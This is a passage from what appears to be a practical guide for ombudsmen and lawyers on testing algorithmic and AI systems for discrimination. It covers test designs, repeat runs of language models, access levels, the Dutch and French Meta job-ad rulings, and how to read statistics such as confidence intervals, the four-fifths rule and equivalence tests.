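|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at a disadvantage mainly in full-time and better-paid jobs. A tester who compared only registrations with hires would have missed this. The hiring figure is also the less reliable one, because Barcelona Activa does not systematically track what employers do with its shortlists.

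The choice of period mattered too. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates was about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 in 2022. Shortlisting became rarer for everyone, falling from about 18% to 9%, but the gap shrank by a larger proportion. Someone who complained about a 2017 decision would get a misleading answer from a test that used only the 2022 records.

The audit can't establish whether the software or the staff caused the gaps. Barcelona Activa didn't record the search terms or the candidates the platform left out, and TalentClue did not disclose how it ranks profiles. The data didn't cover candidates' skills or experience, so some of the differences may have a legitimate explanation. Nearly a quarter of the records lacked the candidate's gender. The same person can also appear in many pairings, so the sample is less informative than a sample of its size would normally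 be.

The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. They may never have registered, the searches may have excluded them, or someone may have deleted their records when preparing the data. An oversight body that saw such a gap would have to ask about it before drawing any conclusion about age discrimination.

If a woman complained that Barcelona Activa never put her forward for full-time jobs, these figures would justify asking the agency for an explanation. To separate the platform's effect from the staff's, a tester could repeat old searches on a copy of the database and record whom the platform leaves out. Staff could then make shortlists from the same profiles with and without names. In *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2026) also insists on accuracy and equal treatment across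 the whole recruitment procedure, because checking each step separately is not enough.

### Cases with known answers

A labelled dataset is a set of cases whose right answers are already known. The tester runs the system on them and counts its mistakes in each group. For a face detection program, the dataset might be photographs of people with different skin colours, all known to contain a face. In Ms A's case, officers create such a dataset by checking every claim in her district, as the terms of reference require.

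This design suits complaints about accuracy because it can show how often the system makes each kind of mistake on those cases. That includes mistakes missing from the respondent's records, since a person the program never detected may not appear in its log.

The result of a test on labelled cases may not hold in normal use if the test cases differ from those the system usually handles. Proctorio raised this objection to the database photographs RTL Nieuws used. The labels can also be wrong. If the tester uses officers' past decisions as the right answers, a system that has learned to copy the officers will look accurate even where they were unfair. The tester should also make sure the developers did not use the same cases to build the system, since it may do better on those than on new ones.

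### Trials in the place of use

Some faults appear only where people use a system. Robin Pocornie's complaint concerned a particular webcam in a particular room, and photographs could not have settled it. In an on-site trial, the tester runs the system under ordinary conditions and separately records the correct result. Police forces have tested facial recognition this way, with volunteers walking through a crowd.

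A trial is also the best way to find out whether staff decide for themselves. Ms A's agency could give officers the same files but show the risk scores only to some of them, chosen at random. If officers who see a high score order many more home visits than those who see the same files without it, the score is influencing their decisions. Because chance determined who saw the scores, the agency could not easily attribute the difference to the claimants.

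The main danger is that the trial does not resemble an ordinary working day. The respondent may put its best staff on duty, install better lighting or choose a quiet week. Officers who know they are being studied may read files more carefully. The tester should therefore choose the place and dates, use the normal equipment and compare the staff's behaviour with earlier records. If the system collects data on passers-by or real claimants, the oversight body also needs to decide beforehand what the tester may keep.

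### Reading the code and the rules

An inspector can sometimes answer a complaint without running the system. If iTutor's software contained age limits, as the EEOC alleged, one line of its rules could prove direct discrimination. A rule that everyone can read is harder to dispute than a statistical estimate. Inspection also suits complaints that a system uses personal data it should not, or applies an unlawful rule.

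The inspector lists the inputs, follows them through the rules to the result, and checks the decision threshold and other settings. This works well for a short list of rules or a simple points system. If a model has learned millions of numerical values from data, even an expert usually cannot tell from those values how the model treats a group. Inspection also cannot measure how many people a rule has affected.

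The usual error is to inspect something other than the system that was in use. The respondent may supply an old version, or keep the settings in a separate file that nobody thinks to request. Staff may also add their own rules. Reading TalentClue's software would reveal that users can filter candidates by sex and age. But only a log of searches could show whether anyone at Barcelona Activa used those filters, and the agency kept no such log.

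### When the system is a language model

A risk score normally comes out the same whenever the tester enters the same data. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, builds an answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece partly at random. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Small changes in wording can also change the answer.

Repeats reveal how often a fault occurs. If a chatbot gives wrong advice in one of ten runs, a tester who asks ten times still has a 35% chance of never seeing it. The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once is:

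- runs = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − share of runs with the fault)

A tester needs 14 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a fault that occurs in one run out of five, 29 runs for one in ten, and 299 for one in a hundred.

Repeating one wording will not show how the chatbot responds to people who phrase the question differently. If it always answers one half of the possible wordings wrongly and the other half correctly, a thousand repeats of a single wording will suggest that it is either always wrong or always right. The typical error in an estimate of the overall share of wrong answers is:

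- typical error = √(variance between wordings ÷ wordings + variance between repeats ÷ total runs)

Suppose the chatbot is wrong 30% of the time on average across wordings, but the error rate for a single wording typically differs from that average by 20 percentage points. An estimate from 100 runs of one wording will typically be off by about 20 points. Running ten wordings ten times each reduces this to about eight points, and running 20 wordings five times each reduces it to about six.

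For a complaint about one answer, a sensible starting point is to run the complainant's own words 30 times and each of 20 rewordings five times. A complaint about a whole service, such as a city's labour law chatbot, also needs many different questions. Before the test, the caseworker should confirm that each rewording has the same meaning as the original. Whoever marks the answers should not know which group or version an answer belongs to.

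Paired tests also need repeats. If an employer uses a language model to rate CVs, the same CV may get two different ratings even under the same name. The tester should submit each version of the CV many times and compare the average ratings. Submitting two identical sets first will show how much the averages can differ by chance alone.

### Keeping the model still

Providers often replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name, so the tester should ask for a fixed version and record its full identifier. *Moral Priming* (Kwakernaak, 2026), a bachelor's thesis on the political leanings of language models, lists names such as "mistral-large-2512" and "gemini-3-flash-preview". These are much more useful to a tester than "Mistral" or "Gemini", although a preview model may not stay available for long.

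A deployer usually adds standing instructions to the model and may let it search documents or the web, both of which can change its answers. The tester should record these along with the identifier, the date of each run, and the setting that controls randomness. Turning that setting down makes the answers more consistent, but the test then no longer reflects what the public uses.

If the provider cannot keep the same version of the system running throughout the test, the tester should finish the runs within a few days and alternate between the groups in random order, so that an update affects them equally. Asking the same control questions every day can reveal an unannounced change. If one happens, the tester should report the answers from before and after it separately.

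If the model has changed by the time a complaint arrives, the deployer's log of the original conversation is the best evidence of what the complainant was told. A test of the new version can show only whether the problem persists. That helps in choosing a remedy, but not in deciding whether the organisation wronged the complainant.

### The Dutch tests of voting advice

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat before the Dutch general election of October 2025. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025) reports that the authority gave them 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked whom the voter should choose. It compared the answers with those of StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting tools that match voters' opinions with party positions.

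In 56% of cases, the chatbots recommended either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. If the profiles equally covered all fifteen parties that had won seats at the previous election, and each profile had one best match, a perfect adviser would have named those two parties about 13% of the time. The chatbots hardly ever recommended some smaller parties, even to voters whose views matched theirs.

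This labelled dataset test was designed well enough to support a public warning. The authority wanted to spot trends early, according to the Dutch trade publication Security Management, and it had no individual complaint to decide. To make a finding against one company, it would need that company's own figures. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that one chatbot named the two parties in more than 80% of cases. If all four chatbots gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 48%. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien mention no model versions, repeats or rewordings, and a company would probably ask about all of these.

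The authority ran a second test before the municipal elections of March 2026. It found that chatbots ignored local parties, according to NL Times' *voting aid*. *The Blind Spot in the Booth*, by the software company Beeble, reports that the authority tested five chatbots and that under 1% of recommendations named a specific local party. This test covered a different kind of election and a different fault, so it could not show whether the chatbots had become less biased since October. Running the original profiles on the new versions would have been a better way to find out.

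The first test led the Dutch interior ministry to open talks with the large chatbot providers, according to a note to the minister (Ministerie van BZK, *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker*, 2026). But the government conceded in a ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that national law is not enough to regulate general chatbots that people use for voting advice.

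### Matching complaints to designs

Ms A objects to how often the agency checks people like her, so her ombudsman would start with past outcomes and add a reconstruction of her scores. In other cases, the complainant's own words are usually a good guide to which test to run first.

| Complaint | Design to start with | What it can prove | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My data were wrong" or "Nobody can explain my result" | Reconstruction | Which entries produced the result | Using today's data or model |
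| "They rejected me because of my age" | Paired test, or inspection if the rules are readable | That age changed the result | Leaving a proxy unchanged |
| "They keep checking people like me" | Past outcomes | The size of the gap among real people | Relying on results only from people who were checked |
| "I never get through, and I don't know where I drop out" | Past outcomes at every stage | Where the gap appears | Ignoring people whom an earlier stage left out |
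| "It makes more mistakes with people like me" | Labelled dataset | Error rates for each group | Using cases unlike the real ones |
| "It doesn't work in my room" or "Staff just follow the computer" | Trial in the place of use | How the system and its users perform together | Testing under better conditions than usual |
| "It uses information about me that it shouldn't" | Inspection of code and rules | Which data and rules the system uses | Reading a version or settings that were not in use |
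| "The chatbot gave me bad advice" | Labelled dataset with repeats and rewordings | How often the advice is wrong | Asking once, in one wording |

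## How much access to the system does a valid test need?

The access a tester needs depends on the question the test has to answer. Ms A's ombudsman needs the agency's records to compare past outcomes and reconstruct her scores. If her complaint were about a public chatbot, the ombudsman's own staff could start testing it the same afternoon. It usually makes sense to ask for the least intrusive access that can answer the question, because the respondent then has fewer grounds for refusing.

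### Five levels of access

| Level | What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | The service as anyone can use it | How the system handled the cases the tester submitted | How it treats everyone else |
| Test account | A copy of the system, or a connection to it, that accepts many invented cases | Whether changing one characteristic changes the result, and error rates on cases with known answers | Whether real cases resemble the test cases |
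| Logs | Records of real cases, with dates and results | The gap between groups of real people, if their group is known | What caused the gap |
| Internal scores | The number behind each result, and the decision threshold | How close each case came to a different result, and what another decision threshold would have done | How the model arrives at the number |
| Code and training data | The program, its settings and the examples it learned from | Which inputs and rules the system uses, and often where a fault comes from | How many people the fault has affected |

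A black-box test is one done without the code, the internal parameters or the training data. Such tests can answer most of what Ms A's ombudsman wants to know. Measuring flag rates requires logs, recalculating the results at decision thresholds of 75 and 80 requires internal scores, and rerunning Ms A's claim requires a working copy of the system.

Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) argue in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, based on a review of mainly American lawsuits, that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a respondent that will not release a sensitive dataset might supply a representative sample or let the tester query the data. The researchers also point out that debates about access focus on models, data, documents and logs, and neglect expertise, computing power and software tools. An ombudsman who obtains a copy of a large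 model gains very little without someone who can run it.

A valid test sometimes requires access to the system's code. American crime laboratories use programs that estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect. Nobody knows the correct figure for a real sample, so a tester cannot compare the program's answer with the truth. After a court ordered the release of the code of one such program, FST, an audit found that it left out some of the less informative parts of the DNA. The description of its method did not reveal this choice, which experts later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. A New Jersey court took the discovery into account in 2021 when it granted a defendant access to the code of a rival program, TrueAllele. But Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which the parties had disputed access to TrueAllele's code, and in 21 of them the court did not order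 its release.

At the other end of the table, a study published by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined how algorithms handle job titles in vacancies, such as the neutral Dutch word for a teacher and the word for a woman teacher. The researchers had no technical documentation, so they entered chosen terms by hand and tried to work out from the results what the algorithm was doing. This method produces so little data that it can reveal a suspicious pattern but not how common the pattern is. The institute later based a finding against one of the world's largest technology companies on a test by outsiders.

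### Job adverts on Facebook

An employer that advertises on Facebook chooses an audience, but an algorithm decides which members of that audience see the advert. Campaigners and researchers suspected for years that the algorithm sorted people by sex. *Automated discrimination*, by the German group AlgorithmWatch, describes the group's own experiment, in which Facebook showed an advert for truck drivers to 4,864 men and 386 women.

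Global Witness, a British campaign group, ran a larger test in 2022 and 2023. It paid Facebook to advertise real vacancies in six countries, including France and the Netherlands. One of the Dutch complainants' lawyers told Anadolu Ajansı that the vacancies came from the recruitment site Indeed and that the pictures and wording were gender-neutral (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*). The group asked Facebook only to show the adverts to adults who lived in the country or had recently been there (Global Witness, *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm*, 2023). Facebook then showed the adverts to the users it considered most likely to click on the link. After about a week, the group looked at who had seen each advert.

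Ekklesia reports that, across the six countries, 90.9% of the people who saw the advert for a mechanic were men, and 78.6% of those who saw the advert for a preschool teacher were women. In the Netherlands, 97% of the people shown a receptionist's job were women, and 79% of those shown a chef's job were men.

This design is strong because it compares adverts with one another. If Global Witness had advertised only for mechanics, Meta, which owns Facebook, could have replied that more men were online that week, or that other advertisers had outbid the group for women's attention. But those explanations would push every advert towards men, so they can't easily explain why, with the same instructions, one advert went mostly to men and another mostly to women.

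The design does not rule out the possibility that Facebook showed the mechanic's job to men because more men are qualified mechanics. MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021) describes an audit that addressed this objection by comparing jobs that require similar skills, such as delivering pizza and delivering groceries. The audit still found differences between the sexes. An oversight body that expects this objection should ask for a test of at least one pair of jobs with similar skill requirements.

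Outsiders could do this because Facebook tells advertisers the sex and age of the people who saw an advert. It gives no breakdown by ethnic origin, so the same adverts could not show whether the algorithm also sorts people that way.

### Two equality bodies, one test

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex when showing job adverts to Dutch users. The complainants were Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation. Their lawyers' summary, Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta’s algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, explains that showing job adverts is a service under Dutch equality law, so Meta must not discriminate in providing it. Global Witness's research established a presumption of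 discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut.

The institute also held that Meta has a duty to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to counter them. Meta had not shown that it was doing so. This may be the most useful part of the ruling for an oversight body without engineers, because it makes the company responsible for producing figures that outsiders can only estimate. Those figures would also show whether a correction has worked.

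Meta had publicly responded to Global Witness that it does not allow advertisers to target job adverts by gender. This did not address the complaint, which was about how Facebook chooses who sees an advert after the advertiser has set the targeting.

The adverts could not show whether the algorithm used sex as an input. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, Meta itself acknowledged that gender can be one of the data points the algorithm uses, and did not refute the suggestion that this could promote stereotyping. A hearing can therefore provide information that a black-box test does not, if somebody asks the right question.

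A few adverts over a week or so are weak evidence about all the vacancies on Facebook, but they were enough for a presumption of discrimination because the gaps were very large and because Meta could have replied with far better data, such as the audiences of every job advert it had shown in the Netherlands. Global Witness had also found differences by age, but the institute did not find age discrimination.

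France's ombudsman and equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, after a complaint from Global Witness and two French women's organisations. It held that Facebook's system indirectly discriminates by treating users differently because of their sex, as Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports. It gave Meta three months to make changes. Meta disagreed and said it was "assessing its options", according to Digital Watch's *Meta rejects French ruling over gender bias in Facebook job ads*.

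Neither body can fine Meta, and the company argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, told Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026 that the Dutch ruling was a precedent, but she did not report an appeal or a change to the algorithm. Meta can evidently make such changes, since it modified its algorithm for housing, job and credit adverts in the United States after lawsuits there over those adverts, according to CNN (2025).

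The same kind of evidence can also fail to produce a result. In an earlier British test, 95% of the people who saw an advert for nursery nurses were women, and 75% of those who saw one for pilots were men. Global Witness took those figures to Britain's equality and data protection regulators. Facebook did not explain the figures when the group asked.

### When the respondent holds the evidence

Ms A cannot copy Global Witness's method because she cannot submit invented benefit claims, and the agency does not tell claimants whom else it has checked. She depends on records the agency controls, as most people do when a system assesses them without their involvement.

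Cen and colleagues describe how this traps claimants in court, who need some evidence about the system to justify a request for access but cannot get that evidence without access. In the case of Eric Loomis, whose judge had consulted a COMPAS score when sentencing him, Wisconsin's highest court thought it sufficient that he could see his score, check much of the information behind it and refer to earlier validation studies. But one person's score cannot show whether the system overestimates the risk for a whole group, and studies of other populations may not apply to the one he belongs to.

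Respondents also argue that the software is irrelevant because people make the decisions. In *Mehrara v. Canada*, a visa applicant wanted to examine Chinook, a tool that condenses applications for immigration officers. The government called it a mere interface, and the court did not order access to the officers' working notes. The Chinook spreadsheets no longer existed anyway, because the department deleted them every day.

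One way round the trap is to choose a legal claim that needs less access. Families of American patients sued the insurer UnitedHealth over a model that they say overruled doctors and cut off care. UnitedHealth replied that the model only guided its physicians. The families were able to proceed with the claim that the company broke its promise to let physicians decide. To prove that, they need to know much more about how staff used the model than about how it calculates. If Ms A's agency has promised claimants that an officer will consider each case individually, the ombudsman could examine that promise without testing the model.

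### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023 Derek Mobley, a Black American over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday, whose software many employers use to screen job applicants. Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software without success, and that it discriminates by race, age and disability. He had no more access to it than any other applicant. One of his better pieces of evidence was a rejection sent at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, which suggested that no human had read the application.

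In July 2024 a federal court in California allowed much of the case against Workday to continue, and in May 2025 it let other applicants aged 40 or over seek to join the age claim. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says employers make the hiring decisions. The case was still in progress when Cen, Ismael and Zheng cited it in 2026 as an example of the barriers they describe.

A rejection in the middle of the night can be enough to start a lawsuit, but to show that older applicants do worse than younger ones with similar qualifications, a claimant needs logs covering many applicants and employers, or the results of bias tests the company has already run. Those results may be hard to obtain. American procedure protects documents prepared for a lawsuit (lawyers' work product), so a company whose lawyers commissioned a bias audit may be able to withhold the report. The underlying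 facts are not protected, so a claimant can still ask for the logs and, if she can afford it, have an expert repeat the analysis.

An oversight body can avoid some of this by splitting its request. It should first ask whether anyone has ever tested the system for differences between groups and, if so, who did it, when and on which version. It should then ask separately for the results and for the data. "We hold no bias-testing data" could mean that nobody ran a test, that a contractor has the results, or that the company ran the test and deleted the figures. A respondent that has to sign an answer to each question cannot easily leave unclear which of these happened. If the respondent relies on an audit but will not release it, the oversight body can give the audit little weight, as the Dutch institute did with Proctorio's.

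### How much access is fair to demand?

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for settling such disputes. A judge first asks whether the claimant could prove the case with what she already has, and whether she could prove it with everything the respondent has. The claimant gets no further access if the first answer is yes or the second is no.

The judge then works out the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged wrong. For biased hiring software, this might be permission to run the system, the employer's settings and a sample of applications. The claimant may ask for something else if it compares well with that minimum:

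- benefit of the requested access ÷ risk of the requested access ≥ benefit of the minimum access ÷ risk of the minimum access

Benefit here means roughly what the claimant would have to spend to get the same access herself. Risk means the harm the respondent could suffer, multiplied by its likelihood. In the third step, the respondent may offer an alternative that serves the claimant's purpose equally well. The respondent may even accept that the court will assume the worst about any evidence it withholds.

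In Ms A's case, the minimum access would be the list of flagged claims, with each claimant's group. Internal scores would add considerable benefit for little extra risk, so the ombudsman should get them too. The software company's code would add little and expose much more. The formula gives sensible answers here, but nobody could put reliable numbers into it. Oddly, when the minimum access carries almost no risk, nearly any further request fails under the formula, however useful it is. The first and third steps are more practical for an ombudsman, who can put the questions in a letter.

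Testing on the respondent's own machines also risks losing the results. When the New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI over the use of their articles, OpenAI gave them two virtual machines on which to search its training data. During the search, the newspapers lost their programs and search results on one of the machines. The Times, which had spent more than 150 hours on the work, blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed the way the newspapers had used the machine. Terms of reference should let the tester save each day's results somewhere the respondent cannot reach.

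### Proving that a fairer model exists

The imbalance in resources is worst when a claimant has to show that the respondent could have used a less discriminatory system, as American employment law may require. Taken literally, this requirement would force a job applicant to build a rival to a model that cost millions. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) try to remove that burden in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* by proving results about models that the applicant doesn't have to train.

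Every possible model can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the gap between the groups' average results on one axis and the model's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, on the other. The lowest achievable loss for each size of gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. A model on the curve cannot become fairer without predicting worse. If the respondent's model lies well away from the curve, a fairer model that predicts just as well must exist.

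The paper's main result is a formula that puts a ceiling on this curve. In simplified form:

- lowest achievable loss at a given gap ≤ B + h(gap)

The term h describes how the loss changes as the gap narrows, and it has the same shape for models of any size. Only B depends on model size, and earlier research suggests how it falls as models and datasets grow. The claimant can therefore train as few as seven small models, each with a different emphasis on equal results. She then fits the formula to them and calculates where the curve would lie for a model as large as the respondent's.

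Suppose the respondent's model has a loss of 0.40 and a gap of ten percentage points, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.40 at a gap of four points. A model with a four-point gap could then predict at least as well, which supports the claimant's case. If the ceiling is above 0.40 at every gap below ten points, the result is inconclusive and does not clear the respondent, because the true curve may lie well below the ceiling.

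She still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and of how much data it learned from. The respondent would normally have to supply everything except the test data. The proof also assumes that the protected characteristic is unrelated to the other inputs, which is rarely true of postcodes or short leases. The formula still worked in simulations where its assumptions failed, but the simulations were small and used artificial data. Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts will accept such evidence as proof, but suggest it could at least support a request for more access.

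In Europe the respondent company has to justify its choice of means, so an equality body can ask it to run this search. The company has the data and the computers, and the method is cheap enough that cost would not be a good reason to refuse.

### When nobody recorded ethnicity or disability

Even with full access to the logs, a tester cannot calculate a flag rate for Ms A's minority if the agency never recorded who belongs to it. Many organisations avoid collecting such data because they fear misusing it or breaking data protection law.

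The GDPR forbids the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, which is one reason tests for sex discrimination are much more common. The EU AI Act created an exception for finding and correcting bias. Originally, under Article 10(5), it covered only providers of high-risk systems. The July 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems. It still applies only when using the data is strictly necessary. Anyone who relies on it must show that other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, would not be enough, must restrict and document access, and must delete the sensitive data once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended.

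The rule is of limited help to an ombudsman. It permits a company to look for bias but gives a complainant no right to make the company collect ethnic data. It also forbids passing the sensitive data to other parties, so an agency might cite it to refuse access to the ombudsman's tester. The ombudsman should name a separate legal basis in the request, such as a national law that allows the use of sensitive data in its investigations. Or it can keep the sensitive data from both sides, as Ms A's ombudsman does by having the national statistics office assign claimants to groups.

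Disability is harder to test for using existing records. A benefits register includes only people who have claimed a disability benefit, and an employer knows only about people who have disclosed a disability. Conditions also differ so much that results for a single "disabled" group can obscure a fault that affects only blind applicants or only people who stammer. Where the records are this poor, a paired test or a labelled dataset may be better, because the tester chooses the test cases and doesn't need a register.

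Testers who must use past outcomes often infer people's groups from surnames, addresses or countries of birth. Errors in these inferences can shift the result in either direction. In Ms A's district, the true flag rates are 15% for Group A and 10% for Group B. A surname method might recognise only 70% of Group A and wrongly place 20% of Group B in it. Another version might never place anyone from Group B in Group A, but find mainly the members of Group A whom the system flags most.

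| How the tester assigns groups | Flagged in Group A | Flagged in Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True membership | 60 of 400 (15%) | 90 of 900 (10%) | 1.50 |
| Errors unrelated to flags | 60 of 460 (13.0%) | 90 of 840 (10.7%) | 1.22 |
| Method finds mainly frequently flagged members | 50 of 280 (17.9%) | 100 of 1,020 (9.8%) | 1.82 |

In the second row, the errors mix the two groups and so shrink the gap. The measured ratio falls just below the 1.25 at which the ombudsman would ask the agency for a justification, although the true ratio is well above it. When errors have nothing to do with who gets flagged, the shrinkage follows a simple rule:

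- measured gap = true gap × (share of assumed Group A who really belong to it + share of assumed Group B who really belong to it − 1)

Here the measured gap is 5 × (0.609 + 0.857 − 1), or 2.3 percentage points. A tester who knows the two shares can reverse the calculation to estimate the true gap, though with more uncertainty.

No such correction works for the third row, where the method exaggerates the gap. This can happen when the tester infers ethnic origin from postcodes and the system also uses postcodes in its score. The people the tester recognises are then the ones the system is most likely to flag.

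The best protection is to ask a few hundred randomly chosen claimants which group they belong to and compare their answers with the tester's guesses, separately for flagged and unflagged people. Some will decline, so the ombudsman should explain that the agency will not see individual answers. If the guesses are equally reliable among flagged and unflagged people in each group, the simple correction is reasonable. If not, the tester should rely on the survey answers or report that the data cannot support a comparison.

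### Keeping the test cases from the respondent

Facebook handled Global Witness's adverts like any others, an advantage that a tester invited in by the respondent does not have. A respondent that knows the test cases beforehand can prepare for them, by correcting the system for those cases alone or by giving them extra attention. This need not be dishonest, since engineers who see a list of likely failures will naturally want to fix them, but the test will then show little about how the system treated Ms A.

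Volkswagen's diesel cars are the standard warning that a system can behave differently when it is being tested. Their software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on the road.

The respondent should know the method, the groups and the measures, since it has a right to comment on the test question. It does not need the cases until the test is over. The tester can deposit a sealed copy of the cases with the oversight body before the first run and release it with the results, so that the respondent can check that nobody chose the cases afterwards to suit the outcome. The respondent should also hand over or freeze the version of the system under test before it learns anything about the cases.

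The tester should then rerun some logged decisions besides Ms A's, without telling the agency in advance which ones, to check that the copy is the system the agency was using. Where the law allows, the tester can also send a few cases through the ordinary public channel and compare the answers with those from the test account.

If the respondent promises to correct a fault, the tester will need new cases for the second test. It is easiest to write, at the start, twice as many cases as the first test needs and keep half of them secret.

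## How should a lawyer read the numbers in a test report?

The report on Ms A's complaint gives a flag rate of 15% for her minority and 10% for the majority population. A lawyer should first look for the counts behind these percentages, which are 60 of 400 people and 90 of 900. A village with counts of 6 of 40 and 9 of 90 would have the same percentages, but two fewer flags in the minority would erase the gap there, compared with 20 fewer in Ms A's district.

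### How much of the gap could be chance

The gap is 15% minus 10%, or 5 percentage points. To judge how far luck may have pushed it up or down, the tester calculates the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate:

- standard error = √[rate A × (1 − rate A) ÷ people in A + rate B × (1 − rate B) ÷ people in B]

Here the standard error is √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 400 + 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 900), or about 2.05 points. Adding 1.96 times the standard error to the gap, and subtracting the same amount from it, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points. Zero lies outside this interval, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. If the system flagged both groups at the same rate, a gap this large would appear in about one test out of a hundred. Statisticians call this figure the p-value. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 5%.

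Lawyers often overstate what the 95% confidence interval and the p-value show. *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, explains that the 95% describes the method. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap. The p-value assumes that there is no real difference, so it cannot also be the probability that there is none. If a lawyer writes that the agency is "99% likely to be discriminating" because of a low p-value, a statistician on the other side will spot the mistake.

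The tester counted everybody in the district, so the agency may object that there was no sample and no chance error. That is true for the day of the test, when the gap was exactly 5 points. But the ombudsman wants to know how the system treats the minority in general, including next month's claimants, and for that purpose treats the 1,300 people as if they were a random sample. Kaye and Stern call this reasoning by analogy and suggest asking how good the analogy is. The analogy would be poor if, for example, a faulty data transfer had affected the district that week.

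The false positive rates, 10% and 6.4%, are weaker evidence. The gap is 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 7.1. If the system had wrongly flagged one fewer person in Ms A's minority, the interval would have included zero. A sensible reader would not let the complaint depend on that one person, because the 5% significance threshold is a convention and results just above and just below it are almost equally strong evidence.

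### Why the same table passes and fails

These results pass the four-fifths rule if the agency's lawyer compares the shares of people who were not flagged (85% and 90%, a ratio of 0.94), but fail it if Ms A's lawyer compares the shares who were flagged (15% and 10%, a ratio of 1.5 to 1). The gap is 5 percentage points either way, but 5 is a small part of 90 and half of 10. The rarer a burden is, the smaller a disparity in it looks when a lawyer compares the people who avoided it.

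In *Jones v. City of Boston*, black police officers who had tested positive for cocaine in the department's hair test denied using the drug and said the test gave false results for hair like theirs. In 2003, 6 of 529 black officers and cadets tested positive (1.1%), compared with 3 of 1,260 white ones (0.2%). Judge Kayatta (2014) noted that one could call this a difference of one percentage point or say that black officers were five times as likely to test positive.

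The trial judge had seen no disparity because the black officers' passing rate was at least 97% of the white officers' rate. Califano and Kappelman (2012) concluded from this ruling that, for employers, another perspective on the same data "may yield a more favorable outcome". The appeals court, the First Circuit, overturned the judge's ruling on disparity in 2014. Two years later, it pointed out that the statistics had settled only the first of three steps to liability.

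Kayatta's opinion also gives a hypothetical example in which a police department with 500 black and 1,200 white officers adopts a policy that leads it to dismiss 90 black officers and no white ones. The policy passes the four-fifths rule because 82% of the black officers keep their jobs. If the rule were applied to dismissals instead, this policy would fail, but so would one that led a department to dismiss a single black officer and nobody else.

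For a burden such as a benefit check, the lawyer should normally compare the share of each group that bears it, and read the ratio together with the gap in points and the counts. Kaye and Stern mention the odds ratio as a more symmetrical measure. In Ms A's district, the odds of a flag are 60 to 340 in the minority and 90 to 810 in the majority, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.6. Counting unflagged people instead inverts the ratio, so neither side gains by switching. However, few people grasp odds intuitively.

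Statistical significance also doesn't show how much a gap matters. If a coin lands on tails in 50.1% of a million tosses, the excess is statistically significant, but it is only one toss in a thousand. The Boston court still refused to require proof that a gap was large before the employer had to answer, because it knew of no generally accepted test for "large".

### Testing whether a gap is small enough

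An ordinary significance test assumes there is no gap and checks whether the data provide evidence against that assumption. A respondent can fail such a test but can never really pass it, because a lack of evidence for a gap doesn't show that the gap is small.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) proposes that auditors of insurance and loan prices use equivalence tests, a method from drug regulation. Before the test, somebody sets a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable gap. The test assumes that the gap is at least that large unless the company provides the data to disprove it.

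The tester calculates a 90% interval and compares it with the tolerance. The tester uses 90% because there are two limits to check, one in each direction, with a 5% risk of error allowed at each. The system passes if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval lies partly inside and partly outside, the verdict is "insufficient information".

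Suppose Ms A's ombudsman had set a tolerance of 3 points:

| Data | Measured gap | 90% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms A's district: 15% of 400 and 10% of 900 | 5 points | 1.6 to 8.4 | Insufficient information |
| Ten times as many people, same rates | 5 points | 3.9 to 6.1 | Fail |
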